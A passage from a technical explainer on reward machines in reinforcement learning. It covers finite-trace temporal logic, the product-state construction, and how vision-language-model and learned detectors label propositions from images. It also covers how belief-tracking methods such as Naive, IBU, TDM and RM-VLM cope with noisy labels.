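| 7 | green circle | {g, c} | u_2 → u_A | 1 | □¬t |

Steps 1 and 7 produce the same image, but only step 7 earns a reward. The second visit to red, at step 4, changes nothing.

If the cell at step 6 had contained the red triangle, the label would have been {r, t}, the machine would have moved to u_R and given a reward of −1, and the episode would have ended one step before green. A detector that wrongly detected a triangle in an empty cell would have had the same effect.

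### What a finite run can settle

After step 7 the remaining formula is □¬t rather than "true". If the episode continued and the agent stepped on a triangle at step 8, the whole formula would be false. The machine avoids this because the episode ends at u_A, so its prohibition applies only until success. A robot that keeps moving afterwards needs a machine that keeps checking the prohibition.

A single step on a triangle permanently refutes "never on a triangle", but no finite run can confirm that the agent will avoid triangles forever, because the next step could be the first violation. One visit to red confirms "eventually red", but no finite run without red refutes it, since the agent might still get there. The finite-trace version of LTL treats the last step of the episode as the end of time, so both formulas are either true or false once the episode ends. In this version, □¬t means "no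 triangle in this episode" and ◇r means "red before the episode ends".

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, classify traces by how they end. A goal trace ends in the accepting state, a dead-end trace ends in the rejecting state, and an incomplete trace ends in neither. An agent that spends a whole episode of Safety in an empty corner produces an incomplete trace. It has not violated the prohibition but has earned nothing, and a prohibition alone would give it no reason to move.

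### Repetition

Loop has no accepting state, and its machine returns to the start after every lap:

- u_0 → u_1 on r ∧ t
- u_1 → u_2 on g ∧ t
- u_2 → u_0 on b ∧ t, with reward 1

Three states are enough for any number of laps because the machine does not need to count them. Li and colleagues' best agents averaged 5.36 laps per episode.

It is harder to write a correct formula for this task. On an infinite run, □◇φ means that φ happens infinitely often, since at every step another occurrence is still to come. If "red", "green" and "blue" now stand for the three triangles, the obvious translation of the instruction is

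□◇(red ∧ ◇(green ∧ ◇blue))

This formula does not enforce the order. It is logically equivalent to

□◇red ∧ □◇green ∧ □◇blue

The first formula holds exactly when the agent visits each of the three triangles infinitely often. If it holds, all three visits occur again after every step. Conversely, if the agent visits each triangle infinitely often, then after any step it will visit red again, then green, then blue, possibly with other visits in between. An agent that circles the triangles in the wrong order, from red to blue to green, therefore also satisfies the formula.

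An agent that goes the wrong way round still receives a reward of 1 every two laps, compared with 1 every lap for an agent that goes the right way. It receives this reward because it visits red, green and blue in order, though with other visits in between. On the first lap, red moves the machine to u_1, blue has no effect, and green moves it to u_2. On the second lap, red has no effect, blue completes the sequence and gives the reward, and green has no effect.

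Over an infinite run, both agents collect infinitely many rewards but at different rates, and a formula that is simply true or false cannot express this difference. If laps take equally long in both directions, reinforcement learning will favour the correct order. A designer who wants the wrong direction to earn nothing can add an edge from u_1 back to u_0 on blue, which stops the backward agent from ever getting past u_1.

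LTL can enforce the cycle too, with a longer formula in which → means "if … then":

((¬green ∧ ¬blue) until red) ∧ □(red → (¬blue until green)) ∧ □(green → (¬red until blue)) ∧ □(blue → (¬green until red))

After red, the agent must not visit blue until it has visited green, and so on round the cycle. No finite run satisfies this formula, because every visit leaves another one still to make. A reward machine translated from it under the finite-trace rules, with a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula, would never give that reward. Loop therefore needs a reward for each completed lap.

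Reward machines can also make reward depend on how long a condition lasts, using an edge from a state back to itself. In an example from Li and colleagues, the machine gives a reward of −1 for every step an agent spends in lava.

### Why the pair of states restores the Markov property

Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state as the state of a larger process. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), the probabilities in the larger process are

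p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

Here L(s, a, s′) is the label for the move from s to s′. The environment behaves as before. The label and the old machine state determine the new machine state. The reward δ_r(u, u′) depends only on the old pair (s, u) and the new pair (s′, u′). Neither expression depends on anything that happened before (s, u), so the pairs have the Markov property.

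Any policy over pairs earns the same expected discounted reward in the larger process as in the original task, so standard algorithms apply. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a table of estimates q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward to expect after taking action a. After each step it moves the relevant estimate towards

r + γ max_a′ q(s′, u′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and a′ ranges over the next actions. The only change from ordinary Q-learning is the extra index u. In GeoGrid, ten layouts of 64 cells give at most 640 environment states, and the three working states of the Sequence machine turn these into 1,920 pairs. Q-learning finds an optimal policy in the limit if it keeps trying every action in every pair. A neural network that receives an image and the machine state as inputs can learn in the same way, but without that guarantee.

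The machine also lets the agent learn more from each step. Suppose an agent in u_0 of the Safety machine steps onto the green circle and receives a reward of 0. Since δ_u and δ_r are known, the agent can work out that the same step in state u_2 would have completed the task and given a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues feed one such experience per machine state to the learning algorithm after every real step, so the agent can learn the way to green before it has reached red. This requires an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from experience its current policy did not produce. Q-learning keeps its convergence guarantee when trained this way.

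One can instead train a separate policy for each edge of the reward machine, for example to reach the coffee as fast as possible. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that this speeds up learning but can produce a worse solution. In their office example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station even when another would make the whole trip to the office shorter. A policy trained on pairs of environment state and machine state to maximise the total reward takes the rest of the trip into account.

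The Markov argument assumes that s describes the environment completely. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the machine state records what the agent has picked up but not where the remaining objects are, and they may be out of view. A policy given the current view and the machine state may therefore lack information it needs. The argument also assumes that the labels are correct.

### The limits of finite memory and a fixed vocabulary

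A reward machine with N states can distinguish at most N kinds of history, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. For example, "visit red five times" needs six states, one for the start and one for each visit. Suppose instead that the agent visits red any number of times and then visits blue, and should receive a reward only if the two counts are equal. Among N + 1 different numbers of red visits, at least two, say 3 and 8, must leave the machine in the same state. Three visits to blue will then produce the same reward in both cases, although the counts match in only one.

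Reward machines can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can distinguish. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that distinguishing others would require an external memory, which they leave to future work.

LTL over finite traces is even more restricted. Reward machines can express everything it can, as Li and colleagues point out, and some things it cannot. For example, a two-state machine can reward every second step on red, but no LTL formula is true of exactly the traces with an even number of steps on red.

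A finite machine can still need an impractical number of states. Without the colour rule, a single machine for visiting all six objects would need 64 states, and each further object would double the number. Running one two-state machine per object keeps the description short, but the policy still has to handle the same number of combinations.

The propositions impose a separate limit, because conditions on edges can combine them freely but cannot add information that the labels lack. Five propositions allow 2³² (about 4.3 billion) logically distinct conditions, although only seven different labels can occur in GeoGrid. If a layout had two red triangles, the five propositions could not express "visit both", because the label would be {r, t} on either one. Parac, Nodari and colleagues state the general requirement that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and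 the end of the episode.

The same limit applies to prohibitions. If a robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer and no proposition refers to the vase, the robot still receives the full reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' general definition is less restrictive, because each machine state can supply a reward function of the environment state, the action and the next state instead of a number. For example, while the robot carries a mug, the function could reward smooth movement without any proposition about smoothness. But if the robot has only a camera, the function would still have to compute that reward from images.

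## How detectors turn images into true-or-false propositions

In the formal theory, the labels are given. Parac and colleagues, for instance, include a perfect labelling function in the environment's definition. An agent with a camera has to rely on an imperfect detector, which someone has to write, train or borrow.

### Code that reads the simulator's state

In a simulator, a few lines of code can determine whether a proposition is true. For example, "the drawer is open" can be set to true once the drawer's stored position passes a threshold. Apart from bugs and debatable thresholds, these labels contain no errors, so researchers use them as ground truth when they measure other detectors. Reading the simulator's stored state is usually called privileged access, because a robot with a camera lacks this information. Language models can also write such code, but it needs the same access.

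Even with full access, somebody has to decide which propositions to define. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that a labelling function should be general enough for every task in an environment but specific enough for the task at hand, so whoever writes it must either keep extending it or foresee all the tasks. They propose symbolic reward machines, which have no labelling function and whose edge conditions are formulas about the numbers that make up the environment's state. For example, an edge could apply when 2 ≤ x < 3 and 4 ≤ y < 5, where x and y are a robot's coordinates in an office. In another of their tasks, a car has to climb the hill on its right, return to the valley and almost stop there, then climb the hill on its left, so the conditions refer to velocity as well as position.

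Krug and Neider's method can also learn the machine from rewards, including the numbers in its conditions. It starts with a single-state machine. When the machine's reward differs from the environment's, it stores the episode, and a constraint solver searches for a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces the rewards of all stored episodes. The user supplies only a template for the conditions, such as a box with unknown edges. In an office with continuous coordinates, the left and right edges of one learned box were off by less than 0.0005.

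When Krug and Neider supplied the symbolic reward machine instead of learning it, agents performed exactly as well as with an ordinary reward machine and a labelling function. They had expected this, since each formula replaces a label. All their tests used coordinates and velocities. The definition also allows images, since an 84-by-84 colour image is a list of 21,168 numbers, but it would be infeasible to write "the drawer is open" as inequalities between pixel values, which change with the lighting and the position of the robot's arm. Symbolic reward machines therefore remove the need for a labelling function where the numbers in the state already mean something, but not where the state is an image.

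### Classifiers and object detectors

The usual method for images is to train a classifier on labelled examples. People mark the frames in which each proposition holds. A neural network learns to output a probability for each proposition, and a threshold, often 0.5, converts each probability to true or false. Li, Klassen and colleagues trained the detector in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* this way, using labelled trajectories.

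Such a classifier can be very accurate on images that resemble its training data, but a new kitchen or a new proposition requires new labels. Labelling is tedious when events are rare. In the recordings from MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent picks up a green object in 0.8% of frames, so a person would have to check about 125 frames for each positive example.

Models pretrained on images and text need far fewer labels. An open-vocabulary object detector finds objects that the user names in ordinary words, without being trained on those objects. Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024) used one to evaluate the propositions of an automaton written by a language model. As Parac and Ardon note, the automaton then controlled the agent directly, and no policy was learned. An object detector outputs names and locations, so it is better suited to "a pedestrian is in view" than to "the window is fully open", which describes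 the condition of an object already known to be present.

### Asking a vision-language model one question at a time

A VLM can answer questions about conditions as well as objects. Parac and Ardon use Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model, without any further training. For GeoGrid and OGBench-Scene, they query it about one proposition at a time, and each query covers an episode. It contains:

- a description of the scene
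- a question that defines the proposition
- two reference frames, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false
- the frames of the episode, numbered and in their true order

The VLM writes a short analysis of the visual evidence and then gives a 1 or a 0 for each frame.

The scene description explains how to read the picture. For OGBench-Scene, it includes what a closed drawer looks like (the front panel sits flush against the box) and where the window's handle is when the window is open (low, near the buttons). The questions can add detail, such as that a partly open window does not count.

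None of these queries mentions the task, so Parac and Ardon can label each set of recordings once and reuse the labels for all four of its tasks.

This takes much less human work than labelling thousands of frames, but somebody still has to write the scene description and provide two correct labels per proposition for the reference frames. The job is also easier with OGBench-Scene's images than with a real camera's, because the robot arm appears transparent and hides little of the drawer or the cube.

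### Lasting facts and momentary events

How a detector should process the images depends on whether the proposition describes a lasting fact, such as "the drawer is open", or a momentary event, such as "a red object was just picked up".

A lasting fact usually stays the same across neighbouring frames. If the drawer is open in frames 40 and 50, it was almost certainly open in frame 45. Parac and Ardon therefore show the VLM only every tenth frame of OGBench-Scene and interpolate the labels in between. Sampling this way would miss nine out of ten events that last a single frame. GeoGrid's propositions can be true for just one step, as the agent crosses an object's cell, so there the VLM receives every frame. A single frame is enough to label them, because the orange highlight is visible behind the shape.

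A detector can't identify a pickup in MiniWorld-Pickup from a single image. The frame after a pickup shows bare floor, as does any frame in which the agent faces an empty part of the room. The detector has to compare the images before and after, so a labelling function that takes two states and an action suits events better than one that takes a single state.

Parac and Ardon show the VLM all the frames of an episode and ask at which frame a particular object, such as the red box, disappears from the environment. They tell it to look for a box that is large and central in one frame and gone in the next, although the camera has not moved. A box that leaves the view because the agent turned away does not count, but if the agent walks right up to the box and no later frame shows it again, the VLM should count that as a pickup. The VLM returns the number of the first frame without the box, or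 −1 if the box never disappears.

The model answers one query for each of the six objects. Its answer may be off by a few frames, so Parac and Ardon move it to the nearest step within four frames at which the agent used its pick-up action. If the red box disappears at step 57, the propositions "a red object was just picked up" and "a box was just picked up" are true at step 57 and false at the steps around it. Showing the model every frame uses more memory, and Parac and Ardon left out eight of the 5,000 recorded episodes because they were too long for the model's input limit.

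The method benefits from two properties of this domain. Each object can disappear only once, so the VLM has to find one moment in the episode instead of judging every frame separately. The recordings also contain a distinct pick-up command, to which a vague answer from the VLM can be attached. A robot arm that closes its gripper gradually has no such command.

### What the accuracy figures hide

Parac and Ardon compared the VLM's labels with ground-truth labels from the simulators. In the table below, precision is the share of positive labels that were correct. The last column is calculated from the others.

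| Proposition | True in | Accuracy | Precision | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid**, all five | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| **OGBench-Scene**, all five | 38.3% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 85.3% | 14% |
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% | 33% |
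| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% | 30% |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.5% |
| **MiniWorld-Pickup**, all five | 1.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.01% |

The 85.7% average for OGBench-Scene combines three very good detectors with two poor ones. The window is fully open in 36.1% of frames, so a detector that always reported "not fully open" would be right 63.9% of the time, more often than the VLM. The VLM is only about 1.3 times as likely to report "fully open" when the window is fully open as when it is not, whereas the ratio for "drawer unlocked" is about 70.

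The three good detectors can use a simple visual cue, either a red handle or the absence of a cube. To decide whether the window is fully open, the VLM has to judge how far a handle has slid, which evidently remained difficult despite its written instructions. Parac and Ardon conclude that their method works best with visually unambiguous propositions. A designer can sometimes choose such propositions, but a task such as "open the window" leaves little choice.

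For rare propositions, accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction and make a poor detector look excellent. Suppose a proposition holds in 1% of frames, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 frames, the proposition holds in 100, and the detector reports 97 of them. It also reports 1% of the other 9,900, which makes 99 false alarms. It is right about 9,898 frames, an accuracy of 99%, but only 97 of its 196 positive reports are correct. In general, if the proposition holds in a share π of frames, then

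precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When π is small, even a low false-positive rate produces as many false alarms as correct reports, and each of them can move the reward machine to a state it should not be in.

Pickups in MiniWorld-Pickup are exactly this rare, and the VLM's true-positive rate there is also 97%. Its precision is 99%, compared with half in the example, because its false-positive rate is about a hundred times lower. The question about disappearance probably accounts for much of this difference. The VLM gives at most one frame per object, and Parac and Ardon tie that frame to a pick-up action. A detector that judged each step separately with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise one or two false alarms per proposition in an average episode of 146 steps.

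Precision also changes with the agent's behaviour. In the GeoGrid recordings, the agent stands on a circle in 4.3% of frames, and the VLM's precision for "circle" is 88.5%. If a new policy stood on circles in only 1% of frames, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 63%. These two rates therefore describe a detector better than precision does, although they can also change when a policy reaches situations missing from the recordings. Measuring them requires ground-truth labels. Parac and Ardon use a small set of labelled trajectories for this, so their method reduces the need for correct labels but still requires some.

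### Copying the labels into a small network

Labelling the recordings took roughly 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one data-centre graphics processor) for GeoGrid, about 70 for OGBench-Scene and about 125 for MiniWorld-Pickup. A single offline training run took 2.5, 4 and 8.5 GPU-hours respectively, so labelling used as much GPU time as 12 to 18 runs. This is practical for a fixed set of recordings, because one round of labelling serves many runs and several tasks.

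Online learning requires many more labels. Parac and Ardon train their online agents on GeoGrid for ten million steps, over 200 times the number of steps in the recordings. At the same GPU time per frame, the VLM would need more than 6,000 GPU-hours to label them, while the training takes about 3. A trained policy also needs labels because its input includes information about the machine's state, and a robot can't wait for a large model at every movement.

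Parac and Ardon solve this by distillation, which means they train a small convolutional network (a standard type of network for images) to reproduce the large VLM's labels. On GeoGrid, the network's input is one frame reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and on OGBench-Scene it is one 64 by 64 frame. The network for MiniWorld-Pickup takes two consecutive frames and runs only at steps where the agent uses the pick-up action. The answer at all other steps must be "no", so skipping them prevents most false alarms.

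The small network can be more accurate than the VLM it learned from. On GeoGrid, its accuracy rounds to 100.0%, and precision for "circle" rises from 88.5% to 100.0%. GeoGrid has only 640 different images, so each appears about 75 times on average in the recordings. If the VLM mislabels an image a few times, the network still learns the label the VLM gave most often. The near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the network would be on layouts that were not among the ten.

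Distillation averages out occasional mistakes but reproduces consistent ones. On OGBench-Scene, accuracy for "drawer open" rose from 74.6% to 81.7%, which suggests that some of the VLM's errors were random. Accuracy for "window fully open" changed little, from 59.0% to 58.3%. If a VLM consistently misjudges a particular handle position, the small network learns that error as part of the proposition's definition.

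### Learning a detector from rewards

A detector can sometimes be trained without labels for individual frames. If the automaton is known and the agent receives correct rewards, those rewards indirectly indicate what the images show. For example, if an episode ends with the reward for reaching the door, the last image must show the agent at the door.

Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, in *Visual Reward Machines* (2023), turn this idea into a training method. A convolutional network takes an image and outputs a probability for each symbol, where a symbol plays the part of a label and exactly one symbol applies at each step. The automaton consists of one matrix M_p for each symbol p. The entry in row u and column u′ is 1 if p moves the machine from state u to state u′, and 0 otherwise. If h_t is the list of probabilities for the machine's states after step t, and x_t[p] is the network's probability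 for symbol p, then

h_t = Σ_p x_t[p] · h_(t−1) M_p

Another matrix converts h_t into probabilities for the possible rewards. The whole calculation consists of sums and products, so gradient descent can adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference between predicted and actual rewards. Training changes only the network, not the automaton.

Suppose the machine is in a state where "door" leads to success, and the network gives the current image a probability of 0.6 for "door" and 0.4 for "empty". The model then predicts success with probability 0.6. Training raises this image's probability of "door" if the reward for success arrives and lowers it otherwise.

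Umili and colleagues tested the method on a small Minecraft-inspired grid. The agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then go to the door, without touching lava. The method learned from images and rewards from 40 episodes, half of them successful, to predict the rewards of whole episodes almost perfectly. A recurrent network without the automaton reached only 40%, largely because it almost never predicted the rarest rewards. Umili and colleagues set aside only eight episodes for testing and describe the experiments as preliminary.

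When the agent learned its policy and the detector together, the detector reached its best accuracy only after about 800 of 1,000 episodes. The detector can learn what a door looks like only from episodes that complete the task, and an untrained agent rarely completes it.

### When a symbol gets the wrong meaning

Umili and colleagues' detector confused the gem with the pickaxe. The agent may collect the two in either order, so swapping the symbols "gem" and "pickaxe" in any sequence leaves all the rewards unchanged. A detector that calls every gem a pickaxe and every pickaxe a gem therefore predicts the rewards perfectly, and more data would not have helped. Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

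The confusion is harmless in that one task, but it matters when the detector is reused for another. GeoGrid's Logic task, for example, treats circles and triangles alike, so a detector trained only on its rewards could swap "circle" and "triangle" and still predict every reward correctly. Using that detector in the Safety task would penalise the agent for standing on circles and let it walk over triangles. Because accuracy at predicting rewards doesn't reveal the swap, researchers have to compare the symbols with correctly labelled images or train on tasks that treat the symbols differently.

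In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train one detector on episodes from many tasks, using 10,000 temporal-logic formulas, each with its own automaton. If the detector swaps two symbols in a way that fits one task, the swap usually contradicts another. The earlier method *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) relied on frequent intermediate rewards to limit such shortcuts. With many tasks, Pannacci and colleagues needed only a reward of 1 when a formula becomes permanently true, −1 when it becomes permanently false, and 0 otherwise.

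Most episodes without a reward teach the detector little and are discarded. But if the detector's symbols imply that the agent has completed or failed the task and no reward arrived, at least one of the symbols must have been wrong, so the episode is kept.

On a Minecraft-like grid with a new random layout in each episode, the detector reached its final accuracy within a million frames, or 5% of the training run. It learned faster on tasks with something to avoid, because a violation produces a reward of −1 long before an untrained agent completes anything. Agents trained with the detector did about as well as agents with ground-truth labels. On tasks that combine several sequences, both had an average return of 1.000, where 1 means success in every episode. On tasks with something to avoid, the average was 0.990 with the detector and 0.992 with ground-truth labels.

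The second environment, a plane with coloured circular zones, was harder because the detector had to judge whether the agent was just inside or just outside a zone, but its accuracy exceeded 95%. On new tasks with more sequences than in training, agents using the detector's labels achieved an average return of 0.930, compared with 0.983 for agents using ground-truth labels. Agents failed at the tasks with prohibitions with either type of label, so the detector was not the main obstacle there.

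These are simple two-dimensional worlds in which every symbol stands for a location. Only one symbol holds at a time, although a designer can avoid this limit by treating each combination, such as "red and circle", as a single symbol. A more basic limitation is that the method needs correct rewards to begin with, so it cannot supply a reward where none exists. Here, the simulator computed the rewards from ground-truth labels. The method could still save work where a person is willing to judge the outcome of each episode but not to label every frame.

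Some researchers also don't assume that the automaton is known. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns the automaton together with the detector, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also treats both as unknown. The names of the symbols are then arbitrary, because swapping any two symbols in both the detector and the automaton's edges leaves the rewards for every episode unchanged. To find out whether symbol 3 means "drawer open", someone has to look at the images to which the detector assigns it.

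## How detector errors put the machine in the wrong state and how beliefs limit the damage

If a reward depends only on the current image, a wrong label affects the reward for one step. In a reward machine the effect lasts longer, because each machine state depends on the previous one. In the following episode of GeoGrid's Sequence task, the detector's only mistake is labeling a red circle as a red triangle at step 0. The tracked state is the machine state computed from the detector's labels.

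| Step | Agent's cell | Reported label | Correct state | Tracked state | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red circle | {r, t} | u_0 | u_1 | 0 |
| 1 | empty | { } | u_0 | u_1 | 0 |
| 2 | green triangle | {g, t} | u_0 | u_2 | 0 |
| 3 | blue triangle | {b, t} | u_0 | u_A | 1 |

The last three labels are correct, but all four tracked states are wrong, and the agent collects the full reward without visiting the red triangle. If the detector instead misses a real visit to the red triangle, the machine stays in u_0, and the visits to green and blue then earn nothing. On the grid the agent can fix this by stepping onto red again, but in MiniWorld-Pickup it can't, because the red box is gone.

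Many wrong labels do no harm, since most edges need two propositions at once and many labels match no edge, but small error rates still add up over an episode. Parac and Ardon flipped each ground-truth label on GeoGrid with a fixed probability and measured how often the tracked state was wrong on the Logic task. A flip rate of 0.5% made the state wrong in 15% of episodes, 2% in 46%, and 5% in 75%. An average recorded episode has 47 steps and five propositions, or 235 labels, so a rate of 0.5% means roughly one wrong label per episode.

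### Three trackers

Li and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to track the machine state in noisy environments without ground-truth labels. The self-driving car example comes from their work. Their agents still receive the correct rewards during training, so a tracking error gives the policy the wrong input but does not change the reward. This makes their setting easier than one where the detector also determines the reward.

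The first tracker, Naive, treats the detector's label as correct. If L̃_t is the reported label and û_t the tracked state, then

û_(t+1) = δ_u(û_t, L̃_t)

The table above looks as it does because Naive cannot represent uncertainty. It moves the machine to the same state whether the detector gives red a probability of 51% or 99%.

Independent Belief Updating (IBU) keeps a belief over machine states, B_t[u], which is a probability for each state u. It needs a detector that outputs a probability q_t(L) for every possible label L. The update considers each combination of an old state and a label, finds the new state to which it leads, and adds up the probabilities:

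B_(t+1)[u′] = Σ_u Σ_L B_t[u] · q_t(L) · 1[δ_u(u, L) = u′]

The last factor is 1 if label L moves the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. Umili and colleagues' trainable automaton, described in the previous section, tracks its state in much the same way.

Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) drops the step-by-step calculation. A model f receives the whole history of observations and actions and predicts the machine state directly:

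B_t = f(o_0, a_0, o_1, …, o_t)

Such a model can be a recurrent network trained on histories labelled with the correct machine state. It can also take the outputs of an ordinary detector and learn to correct for their errors.

### Digging twice in the same place

IBU has a flaw of its own, though it seems a natural fix for Naive. Li and colleagues demonstrate the flaw with a mining robot that moves on a small grid and earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and then delivering it to a depot. Four cells contain gold, and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell the two apart, even after digging. It has only a fixed probability for each cell that it contains gold.

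One of the pyrite cells has an estimated 0.6 probability of being gold. Naive rounds this up to "gold", so after the robot digs there once, the tracked state becomes "has gold" and the robot heads for the depot carrying worthless pyrite.

Now suppose the robot digs at a cell with a probability of 0.3. IBU moves 0.3 of the belief to "has gold" and leaves 0.7 on "no gold yet", which is right. If the robot digs at the same cell again, IBU moves 0.3 of the remaining 0.7 across, which brings "has gold" to 0.51. After k digs, 0.7^k of the belief remains on "no gold yet", so

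B[has gold] = 1 − 0.7^k

That is 0.83 after five digs and 0.97 after ten. The correct value stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, and digging again gives no new information. IBU multiplies the probabilities as if each dig were independent.

The flaw appears whenever a detector's errors are correlated, so that an error at one step makes the same error likely at the next. Errors in images are usually correlated. If a window handle stays at its halfway position for fifty images and a VLM misjudges that position, the fifty answers will mostly repeat one mistake, but IBU counts them as fifty separate pieces of evidence.

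In the mine, it is enough to update the belief only on the first dig at each cell. Earlier methods for small, fully enumerated environments did something similar. This rule is hard to extend to a camera because no two images are exactly alike and nobody has listed which ones share an error. This difficulty motivates TDM, which can learn from data how much a repeated report should change the belief.

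### What a perfect detector could achieve

Li and colleagues also compare the trackers in theory, calling a tracker consistent if, with some ideal detector, it always produces the exact probability of each machine state given everything the agent has observed. All three trackers are consistent when the observation reveals the full state of the environment, because an ideal detector then makes no errors. Only TDM is consistent when part of the state is hidden.

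A coin example illustrates both failures. Someone places a coin heads up or tails up, with equal probability, and never touches it again. The machine moves from u_0 to u_1 on "heads" and stays there. If the agent never sees the coin, the correct belief assigns probability one half to each state. Naive can't represent this belief because it always outputs a single state.

For IBU, suppose the agent sees the coin only at some steps. At the first step it doesn't see the coin, so its belief should be split evenly between u_0 and u_1. At the second it sees tails, which means the coin must have shown tails all along, so all the belief should return to u_0. But IBU cannot use new evidence to correct an old label. It can move belief only along the machine's edges, and no edge leaves u_1, so at least half the belief stays there whatever the detector outputs.

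Consistency is a weak guarantee, though. By the theorem, IBU is consistent in the mine, because the mining robot knows its exact position and that position determines whether a dig yields gold. IBU still fails there because the probabilities it receives are not ideal. Similarly, the consistency of TDM shows only that a good enough model exists, not that training will find it.

The best possible behaviour doesn't depend on which detector the agent has, because a detector only processes observations that the agent has already received. An agent with enough memory and training could learn that behaviour without a detector, but the experiments show that this is far from what happens in practice.

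### Agents trained with each tracker

Li and colleagues used four environments, including the mine. Two of the others are grid worlds with image observations.

- **Traffic Light:** The agent drives along a road to fetch a package and returns home, earning 1 for each stage. A traffic light changes at random intervals, and running a red light brings a penalty that arrives only when the agent gets home. The camera faces forwards, so an agent that reverses into the intersection can't see the light.
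- **Kitchen:** The agent starts in the foyer of a house and earns 1 for leaving once the dishes, the stove and the rubbish are all dealt with. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the agent can't see this until it enters the kitchen. Opening the door and doing a chore each cost 0.05.
- **Colour Matching:** A simulated robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and drives into a portal. There are 18 possible colours, and the car has to learn which name goes with which appearance.

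For each of these three environments, the researchers recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, with ground-truth labels and machine states, and trained the detectors on them. The recordings contain 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. The comparison agents were one with ground-truth labels and one trained with Recurrent PPO, a standard method whose network has a memory but no information about the reward machine. In the mine, the researchers used simpler agents with tables of values instead of neural networks.

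Agents with TDM learned about as fast as agents with ground-truth labels in all four environments and ended at a similar level. The agents that had only a memory made little progress in any of them. Naive and IBU did well in some and badly in others, and the failures follow from the update rules:

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs at the pyrite cell with probability 0.6, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly at one cell | digs at several different cells |
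| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders about outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In Traffic Light, the light is red less than half the time. When the agent reverses, Naive rounds this probability down to "no violation", so the tracked state never records a violation. In Kitchen, IBU makes the same error as in the mine. At every step in the foyer, it treats the 1/3 chance that a chore is done as independent of earlier steps, so after t steps it assigns a probability of 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps this is 98% for each chore, even though the agent hasn't opened the door. Training with correct rewards did not prevent this behaviour.

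Naive succeeds in Kitchen by luck. It rounds 1/3 down to "not done". This is wrong whenever a chore is already finished, but it sends the agent into the kitchen to look. In Colour Matching, the trackers are least certain when the car is just at the distance that counts as touching a pillar. The car can drive closer, so all three trackers support a good policy in that task.

On 100 recorded test episodes of random behaviour, TDM assigned the correct machine state a higher probability than the other two trackers did in every environment. This included Colour Matching, where agents succeeded with any of the three trackers, so a tracker's accuracy on recordings of random behaviour only partly predicts how well an agent will do with it.

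The comparison with Recurrent PPO doesn't isolate the value of the reward machine, because the detectors had learned from 2,000 labelled episodes and Recurrent PPO had not. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the researchers also kept training the detectors on labelled data from the improving policy, so they used well over the number of labels in the initial recordings. A detector for "the light is red" can serve many tasks, but TDM's model predicts the states of one particular machine, so each new task needs new training data. The model may also never learn to recognise a transition that is rare in the data.

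In an early test, Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM from 2024, as the detector. They gave it pictures of Traffic Light and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. Naive and IBU each tracked the machine state nearly as accurately with its answers as with a detector trained on ground-truth labels. The test used recorded episodes of one simple grid world, and no agent learned from GPT-4o's labels.

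### A belief update from measured error rates

Parac and Ardon keep the reusable detector and improve the update. Their method, RM-VLM, combines the VLM's true-or-false labels with information about how often the VLM errs and which labels are plausible in each machine state.

The derivation follows a single step. Suppose the machine is in state u.

1. A true label L occurs with probability P(L | u), called the label prior.
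2. That label determines the next state, δ_u(u, L).
3. The detector reports a label L̃, which may differ from L, with probability P(L̃ | L).

Multiplying these and adding up over all true labels gives the probability that the machine moves from u to u′ while the detector reports L̃. Parac and Ardon call the collection of these numbers the transition-emission matrix:

C[u, u′, L̃] = Σ_L P(L | u) · 1[δ_u(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L)

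The factor P(L̃ | L) comes from the error rates. A true proposition contributes its true-positive rate if the detector reports it and 1 minus that rate if not. A false proposition contributes its false-positive rate if reported and 1 minus that rate if not. The product over all propositions is P(L̃ | L). The new belief weights each old state by its probability and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

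B_(t+1)[u′] = Σ_u B_t[u] · C[u, u′, L̃_t] / Σ_v Σ_u B_t[u] · C[u, v, L̃_t]

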